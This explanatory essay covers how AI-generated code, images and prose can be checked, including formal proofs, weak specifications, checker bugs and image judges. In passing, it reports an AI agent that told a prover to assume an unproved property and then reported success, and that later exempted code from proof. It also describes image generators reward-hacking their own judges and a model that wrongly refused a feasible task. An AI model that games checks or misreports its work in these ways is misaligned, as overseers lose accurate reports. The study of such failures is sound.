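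Finding a proof can take many attempts, but the kernel's result doesn't depend on how many failed or who wrote the proof. An agent can therefore keep retrying without producing the false passes that Stroebl and colleagues found with tests. If the kernel works properly, no program that violates the specification can pass. A correct program can still fail if the agent doesn't find a proof.

AI models have become much better at finding proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked them to write the program and the proof. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

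A year later, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) described EasyProver, a system that uses Anthropic's Fable 5 without further training. An agent tries to prove a statement and can hand parts of the work to other agents, sometimes more than 300. EasyProver proved or disproved all 189 statements in VERINA, a set of small verification tasks in Lean. The models that Bursuc and colleagues tested had together solved 25% of the VERINA tasks in Lean, but they also had to write the programs and had only five attempts at each task.

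Ganguly and colleagues then made a harder set from programs written in Rust, which stores whole numbers in a fixed amount of space. To prove that such a program adds up a list correctly, EasyProver also has to prove that the total never gets too big to store. It proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements about these programs, with 30 minutes for each. The researchers deliberately asked for some false statements when building the collection, so an unproved one isn't necessarily a failure. But all of these programs solve self-contained exercises, while most programming work involves changing existing software.

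### A proof about a histogram

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) applied formal verification to the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. AI agents wrote a formal specification for each issue, using the issue report, the hidden tests and the *reference fix*, the patch the project adopted. Other agents then checked the specifications for mistakes.

One of the issues concerns Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. When it drew a histogram in a certain style, it sometimes cut off part of the chart. The library had worked out the chart's boundaries from a simplified set of points, which could leave out the highest one. In words, the formal specification says:

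- If there are no points, there is no boundary box.
- Otherwise, every point lies inside the box or on its edge.
- Each of the four sides has at least one point on it.

Without the requirement about the sides, a program could return an enormous box that left the histogram as a speck in the middle.

The corrected program starts with a box around one point and expands it whenever the next point falls outside. After each step, the box fits tightly around all the points so far, so after the last step it fits tightly around all of them. A fact like this, which stays true each time a loop repeats, is called a *loop invariant*, and finding the right one is often the hard part of a proof. The proof covers every list of points, while a test would check the box for only one chart.

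Ma and colleagues also required the old, faulty program to fail verification. If it had passed, the specification would have been too weak to detect the bug.

### Patches that pass the tests but differ from the reference

Ma and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.8 fix the 500 issues without any formal specification. Its patches passed the hidden tests on 425 of them (85.0%). Another agent then searched for inputs on which each passing patch behaved wrongly. A computer reran each input the agent found, and the input counted only if the patch failed on it and the reference fix passed. After this audit, 291 patches remained (58.2% of the 500 issues).

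The paper gives the difference of 26.8 percentage points as the share of passing patches that the audit overturned, but the correct share is 134 of 425, or about 32%. The strengthened tests in *SWE-ABS* rejected a smaller share, 20%, although those patches came from 30 different agents. An appendix describes this audit as not yet run, which contradicts the paper's main results and its list of completed runs. The same appendix reports that a similar audit in another setting found confirmed faults in 122 of 421 passing patches (29%), so the 32% figure is at least plausible.

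A patch that differs from the reference fix isn't always wrong, because the reference is only one programmer's solution. In an issue about scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the person who reported the problem wanted none of the cut-off values returned by a function to exceed 1. The maintainers instead made the first value infinity. A patch that did what the issue asked would fail the hidden test, so it wouldn't be among the 134. However, a reference fix can also contain less obvious choices that the issue never mentions. The audit discards examples that test something the task doesn't require, but it can be hard to judge what the task requires when the specification itself was based on the reference.

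The audit can also miss faults, because it counts a patch as correct if the agent finds no example or the result is unclear. The true share of passing patches that are wrong could therefore be higher or lower than 32%.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the same audit rejected about 72% of the passing patches, reducing the success rate from 61.2% to 17.4%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the tests there check a smaller part of each change. But the reference fixes are also about ten times as long as in SWE-bench Verified, while the issue descriptions are about the same length. Programmers therefore have to make many more decisions that the description doesn't settle, so two correct patches are more likely to differ. OpenAI also judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks to be broken. For these reasons, the audit doesn't show that 72% of the passing patches were wrong.

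### Who writes the specification

When Ma and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 correct specifications, it passed the hidden tests on 94.0% to 96.2% of SWE-bench Verified issues, depending on the verification tool, compared with 85.0% without them. Some of the improvement came from learning where to make the change, since telling the model only which functions and files to edit raised its score to 88.2%. The specifications added about seven points to that. For a few issues, including the one about scikit-learn, the specification also included a requirement that the hidden tests checked but the issue omitted.

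Requiring the model to write its own specification and prove that a program met it did not improve its results. The model passed the tests on 83.8% to 85.6% of the issues.

To find out why, the researchers had the model write specifications without patches, and three AI auditors examined each one. On average, about 56% of the specifications passed, from 46.0% with one verification tool to 61.4% with Lean. The most common problem was covering too little of the required behaviour, which affected 42.5% of the specifications. About 13% contradicted the intended behaviour, so a correct program could fail to meet them.

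A bug in Django shows how a specification can leave out what matters. If someone entered the year 1234567821345678 in a date form, the server crashed. The code already caught one kind of invalid date and returned its parts as text, so Opus 4.8 made it catch this kind too. The model's specification allowed either a valid date or a fallback, but didn't say what text the fallback should contain. The proof succeeded on the first attempt.

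The patch stopped the crash but failed the hidden tests. It returned "1234567821345678-1-1", whereas the reference fix returns "0-0-0", which the form then rejects as invalid. The model had printed the wrong string while checking its work and concluded from it that the bug was gone. A better proof wouldn't have caught the error, because the specification didn't distinguish between the two strings. In a separate run, the model wrote a specification with the same gap and made the same change.

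Auditing the specification can still help predict whether a patch works. The researchers used one of the verification tools to audit the specifications that the model had written alongside its patches, without showing the auditors the patches or test results. Patches failed the hidden tests 2.1% of the time when their specifications passed the audit, compared with 22.3% when they didn't. But 58% of the specifications written alongside successful patches also failed the audit, so a failed audit doesn't mean that the patch is bad.

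Specifications in structured plain English raised the test score even more, to 97.8%, but only 80.0% of the issues had a patch that also survived an agent's search for faults. With formal specifications, 93.6% to 95.0% met the stricter standard, which required a verified program and a patch that matched it. This comparison probably favours the formal specifications somewhat, because AI judges compared those patches with the verified programs, and that check may be easier to pass than the search for faults.

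A formal specification didn't help Opus 4.8 on the larger tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The model passed the tests on 55.8% to 59.9% of them with a formal specification and 61.2% without one. Ma and colleagues think the formal specification drew the model's attention to the central part of the change and away from the rest. A plain-English specification raised the pass rate to 73.1%, but only 31.4% of the tasks had a patch that passed the tests and in which the search for faults found none.

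### Proofs that establish very little

A specification can be so weak that almost any program meets it. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns zero can be formally verified, even though it gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why a high verification rate may mean little.

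Researchers repeated an earlier team's method for producing verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of short exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had still proved some useful facts about those programs, such as that they eventually stop, but not that they give the right answer. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. The other 3.4% had a postcondition that didn't, though it could still be meaningful.

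In the researchers' own system, every program had to meet a separately defined specification. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of exercises and 14.8% on another. Bursuc and colleagues found similar problems when they inspected a sample of their successful results by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and in another 15% the AI models had translated the specifications badly from another language.

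People make these mistakes too. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports significant bugs in specifications for Amazon's code. One of these bugs led Amazon to audit several of its software libraries.

Testing the specification can expose some of these weaknesses. One method turns the postcondition into a program and runs it on right and wrong answers. A postcondition that accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7 is too weak. Ma and colleagues similarly checked that their specifications accepted correct programs written in different ways and rejected deliberately faulty ones. But someone still has to know which answers are wrong. The researchers state that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches a request in ordinary language, because the request has no exact meaning for a proof to start from.

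### Code and changes that the proof doesn't cover

A proof about a real project usually can't include all of the project's code. In the histogram example, the program calls an existing function to get the points, and the proof assumes, as an *axiom*, that this function can return all of them in order. Ma and colleagues tested their axioms by running the real functions on many inputs, but these tests have the same limits as any others.

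How much a proof has to assume depends partly on the tool. Across the 500 issues, the researchers needed 264 axioms with Nagini, a verifier for Python, but only three with Lean, because they could usually describe the existing functions in full in Lean.

The patch can also differ from the verified program. Lean can't verify Python directly, so the model writes one version in Lean and another in Python, and the proof applies only to the Lean version. Three AI judges decide whether the two do the same thing, and in nearly 5,000 comparisons they rejected only 24 pairs. If they miss a difference, the Python patch can contain a bug that the Lean version doesn't have.

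Some code changes have no effect that this kind of specification can describe. The researchers couldn't build a useful proof for 22 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Sixteen of the 22 only moved or renamed code. One, for example, renamed a web browser's "buffer" command. The old and new programs calculate the same values, so they meet the same specification. An ordinary test can easily check for the new name.

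### Faults outside the proved part

A program can also fail in a part that nobody tried to prove correct. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved much of it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data below a certain size and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but the project proved other properties too.

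kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent doing the testing wouldn't know the code was verified. Over 105 million runs, mostly on randomly altered files, the agent found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code. It did find two bugs in code that the proofs didn't cover.

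One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The program tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure, and crashed.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every running Lean program relies on. The proofs had assumed that this code worked. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. If *n* is the largest number the computer can hold, the sum is too large to store and wraps around to 23. The program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into a space of 23 bytes. This can overwrite other data in memory, and attackers often exploit faults of this kind.

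*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) found the same pattern in CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. None of its known bugs were in the verified parts, and most were in the last stage, which writes out the machine instructions. Proofs seem to work very well where people apply them, so a user needs to know which parts of a program they cover.

A proof can also cover part of a program without covering the property that matters. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes using AI agents to write security software and prove statements about it. The prover established 49,280 statements, but for most of the software these only ruled out certain failures while it was running, such as reading outside a list, and didn't show that it did its job.

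One program was meant to make secure connections using SSH, a standard method for controlling another computer remotely. It had to create its encryption keys by combining several values in a fixed order, but the agent swapped two of them. Every proof still succeeded, because the written specification did not include the order. The opening exchange with another computer also succeeded, and the mistake appeared only when the program sent its first encrypted message to OpenSSH, a widely used program that follows the standard.

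A program can also return the right result but take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, which can help an attacker guess the key. A proof about results doesn't cover timing, so Philipp tested for this with separate tools.

The agents also took shortcuts. When one couldn't prove a property of an encryption program, it told the prover to assume the property and then reported success. Philipp noticed and banned this, but the agent later began marking pieces of code as exempt from proof. He couldn't ban that entirely, because some code, such as the part that communicates over a network, has to be exempt.

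The work still took much less human time than doing it by hand. For one encryption method, Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agent, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof.

### When the proof checker is wrong

How far a proof can be trusted depends on the program that checks it. In Lean, that program is the kernel, which is small partly so that people can examine it closely and write their own versions. A presentation from Lean (2026) lists several of these. If a bug makes one version accept a false proof, another may still reject it.

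Proof checkers can have bugs that make them accept false proofs, and a second checker doesn't always catch the error. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a bug, fixed that July, that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, true or false. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have that bug, but it had a different one, and an attacker could have combined the two to fool both checkers. Lean reports that nanoda also accepted a false proof that exploited another kernel bug.

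People can also weaken the check by choosing to trust more than the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of nonsense that Lean accepted as a proof of the theorem. These lines use an option that lets a proof rely on the results of compiled code. In one rare case, the compiled version of a function for cutting up text returned the whole text, while its logical definition gave an empty result. Together, these results imply that a non-empty text is empty, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

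The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Anyone who used Lean to list what the proof depended on would have seen the extra assumption. Ganguly and colleagues automate a similar check in EasyProver. Its agents can't change the statement they have to prove, and the system rejects any proof that uses an assumption not on an approved list.

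## How generated images can be checked

A proof about a program needs a specification with exact rules, but people usually ask for a picture in a sentence or two. Suppose a bicycle shop wants "a red bicycle against a white wall, no people" for its catalogue. Before using the picture, the shop could ask four questions about it:

- *Does it contain what the shop asked for?* There should be one red bicycle, a white wall and nobody in view. A computer can check this with fixed rules if the objects are simple enough. Otherwise it takes a person or a learned judge.
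- *Is it well made?* The bicycle might have no chain, or spokes that blur into the tyre. People notice many such faults, and developers can train learned judges to look for them.
- *Does it suit its purpose?* A dramatic shadow might look good on a poster but hide the gears that customers want to see. A computer can check practical requirements such as the size in pixels, but the rest depends on what the picture is for.
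- *Is what it depicts true?* If the shop sells one particular model, the picture must show that model's handlebars and brakes. Someone has to compare it with the real bicycle, because the pixels alone can't settle the question.

A picture can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) reports that image models can produce impressive pictures but often get the number or colour of the objects wrong. A picture can also match the request and have no visible faults, yet show a bicycle that the shop doesn't sell.

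### Coloured shapes and fixed rules

The nearest thing to a test suite for pictures comes from Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*. In their benchmark of 10,000 tasks, an image model has to draw coloured circles, squares and triangles, and Python programs check the result without using any AI model. Each task goes through these steps:

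1. A program makes up a scene, giving each object a colour, shape, size and position.
2. It lists constraints that are true of the scene, such as "there are three cyan circles", and picks some of them as requirements.
3. It turns the requirements into a prompt, using a ready-made phrase for each. One prompt begins "Place the purple circle below the yellow square."
4. An image model draws a picture from the prompt alone.
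5. Another program finds the objects in the picture. It sorts the pixels by colour, joins neighbouring pixels of the same colour into objects, and works out each object's shape from its outline.
6. A separate function checks each requirement, and the picture passes only if it meets all of them.

The picture doesn't have to look like the original scene, since any arrangement that meets the requirements will pass.

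Starting from a scene guarantees that a task is possible. Without one, requirements can be impossible to meet together even when any two are compatible. For example, shape A can't contain B while B contains C and C contains A. Starting from a scene also shows when a model is wrong to refuse. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image declined one task on the grounds that nine red squares couldn't stand in one column without all being in the same row, but nine squares stacked on top of each other meet both requirements. Li and colleagues also tested the checker on every task. It had to accept a picture of the original scene and reject the same picture after they changed one of the requirements.

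The rule for "left of" shows how simple these functions can be. To decide whether group A is to the left of group B, it takes the average horizontal position of the objects in each group, measured from the left edge, and requires a minimum gap of *m* pixels:

average position of B − average position of A ≥ *m*

Suppose *m* is 24 and a red circle is centred 100 pixels from the edge. A blue square centred at 180 pixels passes because the difference is 80, but one centred at 110 fails because the difference is only 10. During training, the failed picture still gets partial credit of 10/24, or about 0.42, so the model can learn from a near miss.

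Even this rule depends on an interpretation of "left of". It uses average positions, so two red circles at 50 and 250 count as left of a blue square at 200, although the second circle is to the square's right. A separate "all left of" requirement covers prompts where every circle has to be on the left.

OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 solved 87% of the tasks, including 98% of the simplest fifth and 66% of the most complex fifth. On a harder set of 720 tasks, the best model, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, solved 21%. The seven models tested on this set nearly always got individual colours and shapes right, but when a task required equal numbers of two kinds of object, they met that requirement only 31% of the time on average. Models also added objects their prompts didn't ask for. Given a prompt for an orange circle on a plain pink background, one added vases, a bowl and an apple.

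### From shapes to bicycles

This check works because the prompt comes from a formal specification, so each phrase in it corresponds to a known rule. Flat shapes on plain backgrounds are also easy to find in the pixels. A shop owner, by contrast, starts with a sentence, and someone then has to decide what would satisfy it, which is where many software tests go wrong.

The rules for checking images still depend on human judgement. Li and colleagues used 3,947 human judgements to decide, for example, where purple ends and pink begins, or how close two shapes must be to count as touching. These judgements gave no stable boundary for absolute size, so the tasks only compare one object's size with another's.

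A checker that applies a fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same picture, but the verdict can be wrong. In an audit of 508 pictures, each testing a single requirement, one such checker agreed with a person 89.4% of the time. After the researchers adjusted the checker using the person's labels, agreement rose to 94.7%. The second figure probably overstates its accuracy, because it was measured on the same pictures used for the adjustment.

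The rules cover eight colours, three shapes and plain backgrounds. A similar rule for finding a bicycle would be very hard to write, because a bicycle can appear in any colour, from any angle and partly hidden.

Training on the shapes also helps with other pictures. The researchers used the checker's scores to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a freely available image model, on easy tasks. Its success rate on the benchmark rose from 2.8% to 28.3%. On 160 ordinary prompts unrelated to the shapes, people preferred its pictures to the original model's 71.6% of the time. On one standard test, it improved mainly in position and counting. Appearance got slightly worse, and in one picture the trained model drew a vase as a flat shape with no shading. A shop that used this model might get better pictures on average but would still have no rule for checking the bicycle.

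*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) applies fixed rules to more realistic pictures by using a vision model, an AI model that can take pictures as input, for part of the checking. One of its prompts requires 23 dice that add up to 131. The vision model draws a box around each die and reads its number, then a script counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. For a compass needle that must point at the setting sun, the vision model marks the needle and the sun's outline, and the script checks whether a line through the needle crosses the sun.

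On 117 hard questions, the vision model agreed with people 68.4% of the time when it answered directly and 91.5% when it marked the evidence first. The script's arithmetic is exact, but its total will be wrong if the vision model overlooks a die. The method also takes a lot of computation, with about 60 readings by the vision model to check one picture. If the model repeatedly fails to mark the evidence, the picture gets no score. This happens more often with pictures from weaker image models, so leaving those pictures out may make the weaker models' results look better than they are.

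### Learned judges for ordinary prompts

Most automatic checks of ordinary pictures rely on machine-learned models. GenEval, a widely used benchmark from 2023, has 553 short prompts such as "a photo of three apples". An object detector trained on everyday photographs checks for the objects, and a second model identifies their colours. A formula then compares the positions of the boxes the detector draws around the objects. When GenEval was new, its results matched people's judgments on 83% of pictures.

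The GenEval benchmark has become less accurate over time. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgements of pictures by eight image models released over about three years. Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, scored 44.8% on GenEval and 42.5% with human judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025, scored 75.4% on GenEval and 93.1% with human judges. That 17.7-point gap is much larger than the improvements of two or three points that developers often announce on GenEval.

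Kamath and colleagues use the term *benchmark drift* for when image generators change but the detector that checks their images does not. The photographs used to train the detector usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector recognised a table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but mistook one from a newer model for a bench.

Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) found more signs of this in *EPIC*, where they had GPT-5.5 examine 227 pictures that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them (84%). GenEval had failed one because it classified an apple as pink instead of red, and others because it didn't detect a baseball bat. GPT-5.5 is also a learned judge and may be too lenient. The audit covered only failed pictures, so it doesn't show what share of good pictures GenEval rejects or how many bad ones GenEval accepts.

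Switching to a newer judge may help only for a while. Kamath and colleagues used a single question to ask three generations of a vision model whether a picture matched its whole prompt. Each generation's answers matched people's judgments best on pictures from image models older than itself, and less well on pictures from newer ones. Asking a separate question about each object, attribute and relation reduced the problem. But on the harder prompts of GenEval 2, this method gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image an average score of 44.6 out of 100, while people judged only 31% of its pictures entirely correct. The average isn't strictly a pass rate, and reading it as one would overstate how often the model gets a picture entirely right.

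With a good enough judge, an image generator could work in a loop, much as a coding agent does. Mun and colleagues built a system that splits a prompt into separate requirements and checks each one, mostly with specialised vision tools. If the image fails a check, the system edits it or starts again. This raised the generator's score on GenEval 2 from 34% to 71%.

The loop has the same weakness as one that relies on imperfect tests. According to GPT-5.6 Sol's review of 1,000 of the checker's decisions, 91.7% of the requirements that the checker passed were actually met. If the errors were independent, a picture that passed on five requirements would meet all five only about 65% of the time. The checker also failed to confirm 38% of the requirements that were met, which can make the system try to fix a picture that was already right.

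In a blinded comparison on a different set of prompts, people also found no significant difference in quality or match to the prompt between the system's pictures and those of four other methods, including the same generator without the loop. This doesn't refute the gain on GenEval 2, where many prompts are unusually complicated, but the gain may not carry over to ordinary requests.

### Training a generator against its own judge

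A judge becomes less reliable when developers train a model to satisfy it, just as tests become less reliable when an agent works to pass them. Some newer models can draw pictures and answer questions about them, so a developer can have a model score its own work. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) trained one such model to raise its own ratings of how well its pictures matched their prompts.

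In one version, the judge was frozen so that training couldn't change it. The model's ratings of its own pictures rose, but its GenEval score fell by 7.6 points. GenEval makes mistakes of its own, but the average score from three other outside judges fell too, so the model had learned to draw pictures that the frozen judge overrated. The pictures were still varied and coherent, but they matched the prompts less closely. In one, a cat turned from a window to face the viewer, and in another a white truck became a van.

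In another version, the judge shared the parts of the model that training was changing, and the GenEval score fell by 9.4 points. Training now damaged the judge as well. Chen and Pan tested it on pairs of good and bad pictures they had prepared in advance, and its chance of ranking the good one higher fell from about 81% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

Freezing the judge prevents this damage, but the frozen judge keeps its blind spots and goes out of date as the model's pictures change. The correlation between its ratings and the outside judges' scores fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training. Chen and Pan got much better results by having the outside judges score about one picture in 16 and using those scores to correct the model's own ratings. With this method, the GenEval score rose from 49.5% before training to 60.2%. The outside judges are learned models too, but they don't change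 with the generator.

### Workmanship and purpose

Many models trained to score images are poor at detecting visible faults. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images in which one image had a visible fault and the other didn't. They measured how often each of eight existing models gave the higher score to the one without the fault, counting a tie as half right. The best model was right 68% of the time. One trained on people's preferences was right 53% of the time, little better than guessing, and two others did worse than guessing. A model that the researchers tuned to detect such faults reached 80%.

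Training against judges like these can make the faults common. As their scores rose, models in the same study learned to produce garish colours, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head.

Judges trained on people's choices can miss specific errors in an image. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on about five million votes from Arena, a public ranking in which people choose between two AI-made pictures. The judge captured general appeal but largely missed failures such as leaving out an object from the prompt. When they trained an image model using only this judge's scores, the scores kept rising while the real quality levelled off and then fell.

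The researchers added checklists of what each picture should and shouldn't contain, but whether an extra object is a fault depends on what the user wants. A woman or some flowers may be a welcome addition to an Impressionist painting of a country road, but would probably spoil a minimalist one. Ban and colleagues used a language model to classify how literally to take each prompt. Its labels for whether to be strict matched human labels for 89.5% of 400 prompts. But the prompt was its only input, whereas the owner of the bicycle shop knows that the catalogue prints its text across the top of each picture, and can see at once when a bicycle is drawn too high.

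### Charts and drawings made by code

A coding agent can make a picture by writing code, such as a chart in Python or a drawing in SVG, a text format that lists a picture's shapes with their positions and colours. Running the code shows that it produces a picture, but not that the picture is right. For example, the Matplotlib histogram lost part of its chart.

Suppose an agent draws the red bicycle in SVG, with two wheels, a frame and a white rectangle for the wall. Software paints SVG shapes in the order they appear in the file, so if the wall comes last, it covers the bicycle. The file opens without an error, and a program searching the code will find every part, but the picture is plain white. Someone has to check the finished picture as well as the code.

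Charts can mislead in less obvious ways, even when every number on them is correct. Suppose the shop had 40 orders in January, 50 in February and 60 in March, and the agent draws a bar chart whose vertical axis starts at 30. March's bar is then three times as tall as January's, although orders grew by only half. A test could catch this by requiring the axis to start at zero.

Code makes some of this checking easier. The program contains the exact values it draws, so a computer can compare each one with the shop's records instead of estimating bar heights from pixels. Li and colleagues mention earlier work that scores drawing programs by the geometry of the result, or by comparing it with a reference picture, which must itself be correct. Neither method would reveal a mistake in the shop's records, which would make the chart false however well the agent drew it.

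In *GenOlympiad*, Hu and colleagues gave the same difficult prompts to image models and to coding models, which had to write a web page that draws the picture. GPT-6 Astra's pages met every requirement on 40.5% of the scored tasks, against 23.9% for the best image model, Nano Banana Pro. But an AI judge found GPT-6 Astra's pictures less attractive, scoring them 4.61 out of 10, compared with 5.08 for Nano Banana Pro and 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

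The coding models' lead seems to come largely from planning. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the image model's score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%, not far below the 37.5% Sol achieved by writing code. On tasks with a hidden calculation, such as drawing 23 dice that add up to 131, a language model can choose the numbers in advance. Rewriting the prompts for these tasks raised the image model's score from 6.5% to 55.8%, slightly above the 53.3% Sol achieved with code. Code kept a clear advantage on perspective and three-dimensional objects, where Sol scored 28.2% and the image model with rewritten prompts scored 12.5%.

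### Judging a picture at a glance

For one picture and a simple request, people can largely do without these methods and just look at the picture. When Kamath and colleagues had three people label each GenEval picture, all three agreed 85% of the time.

A careful person can finish checking a picture, which is rarely possible with a program. Anyone who looks at the picture of the bicycle sees the whole output, and it will be the same tomorrow, while running the bill splitter once shows only what it does with one bill.

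Some details of a picture are easier to check than others. The shop owner can see immediately that the bicycle is red and that nobody is standing next to it. A missing chain is easier to overlook, and adding up 23 dice takes patience. To tell whether the brakes match the real model, the owner has to know that model or have one to compare. The Arena votes suggest that people choosing the better of two pictures often overlook a missing object. Kamath and colleagues asked their labellers separately whether each picture matched its prompt and whether it was well made, so that one answer wouldn't influence the other. A shop could use a short checklist to keep these questions separate.

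The number of pictures also limits checking. At ten seconds each, checking 500 pictures takes about 83 minutes, which a shop could manage for a yearly catalogue. If its website generates a new picture for every visitor, nobody can check them all before they appear, so the shop has to rely on unchecked pictures, much as it relies on a program to handle orders it was never tested on. The shop can still inspect a random sample and use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the share of faulty pictures, as long as the inspector would notice the faults and the shop keeps using the same generator for the same kind of request.

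## How generated prose can be checked

Prose usually takes longer to check than a picture. A 2,000-word report takes about ten minutes to read, and afterward the reader may still not know whether its statements are true. But some requirements for a text are exact enough for a computer to check.

Suppose the bicycle shop's owner asks an AI model for a report on whether to sell electric bicycles. The report should have at most 2,000 words, quote the city's transport plan, link to its sources and add up the costs. A short program can check all of this, but a bad report can still pass:

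- *Length.* The program counts the words, and 2,000 words of nonsense would pass.
- *Quotations.* The program searches the plan for the exact words. If the plan contains the sentence "It would be a mistake to think that demand is falling", the report can quote it as "demand is falling".
- *Links.* The program opens each link and records whether a page comes back. The page may be about something else.
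- *Sums.* The program adds $1,200 for charging equipment, $850 for tools and $400 for training, and gets $2,450. It can't tell that the report left out insurance.

These checks can also reject good work. A correct quotation may fail because the original has a line break in the middle, and a page behind a paywall can look like a broken link.

### Mathematical proofs

Computers can check some mathematical writing much more thoroughly, sometimes with just a calculation. The Jacobian conjecture held that any polynomial mapping with a constant, non-zero "Jacobian determinant" can be reversed. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes a three-dimensional counterexample short enough to fit in a social media post. Its determinant is always −2, but it sends several points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. Other mathematicians could easily verify both facts.

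The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture needed a different kind of check. The conjecture is about polytopes, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. On a cube, the shortest route along the edges between two corners is at most three edges long, so the cube's *diameter* is 3. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that a polytope with *n* sides in *d* dimensions has a diameter of at most *n* − *d*, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010, and *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture* (2023) gives a machine-checked version. His example exceeded Hirsch's limit by only about 5%, and mathematicians still wondered whether the diameter was always at most some polynomial in *n* and *d*, such as *n*²*d*.

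The answer matters in linear programming, which finds the best choice under constraints, such as the most profitable mix of bicycles that fits a shop's budget and storeroom. The possible choices form a polytope, and the simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. If even the shortest route can be extremely long, no rule for choosing the next edge can make this method fast every time.

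In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI model's proof that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false, according to *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026). Kalai had led an open online attempt to settle the question in 2010. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the paper comes with proofs of its main results in Lean, the language whose kernel checks every step. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts wrote that she hadn't looked at the proof but believed the result because of the Lean certificate. Nobody could check the result by building an example and measuring it. An AI model told Huiberts that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with about ten quintillion digits.

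Most code never gets such a strict check. The Lean proof covers every polynomial that anyone might propose as a limit, while tests cover only some cases, which is how faults got past the test suite of Bun's Rust version.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, but this can take little work compared with reading the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One is a 199-page proof of a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude proved in full the following month. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the formal statement of the partial result takes nine lines and uses a definition already in Lean's mathematics library. A mathematician who trusts Lean can therefore check nine lines instead of 199 pages. But Lean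 checks only the formal version, so the written paper could still contain a mistake in its explanation.

Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. Readers had to rely on the written argument for the rest, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of these results "could have issues". Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to errors. Leech and colleagues count another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for advanced mathematics.

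A proof checker also lets people divide a large problem into pieces, solve them separately, and recombine them with confidence that every piece is correct, as Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains. Checking every sentence of ordinary prose does not provide the same guarantee.

### Splitting, searching, comparing and deciding

Suppose the shop's report contains the sentence "Sales of electric bicycles in the city doubled between 2023 and 2025 because of the new cycle lanes." A person or an AI model can check it in four steps, and each can go wrong:

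1. *Split the text into claims.* The sentence makes one claim about sales and another about their cause. A checker that extracts only "sales doubled" loses the cause, the city and the dates.
2. *Find sources.* The sales figures may be in a trade report that the checker can't open. A search may also return five articles that look independent but all copied the same press release.
3. *Compare each claim with the sources.* An article may show that sales doubled nationally, or that revenue doubled because prices rose. It is easy to accept either as support, because the topic and the number match.
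4. *Decide.* One source may show that sales doubled while another shows a rise of 60%, so the checker has to choose which to trust. Even if every source agrees about sales, none of them may show what caused the increase.

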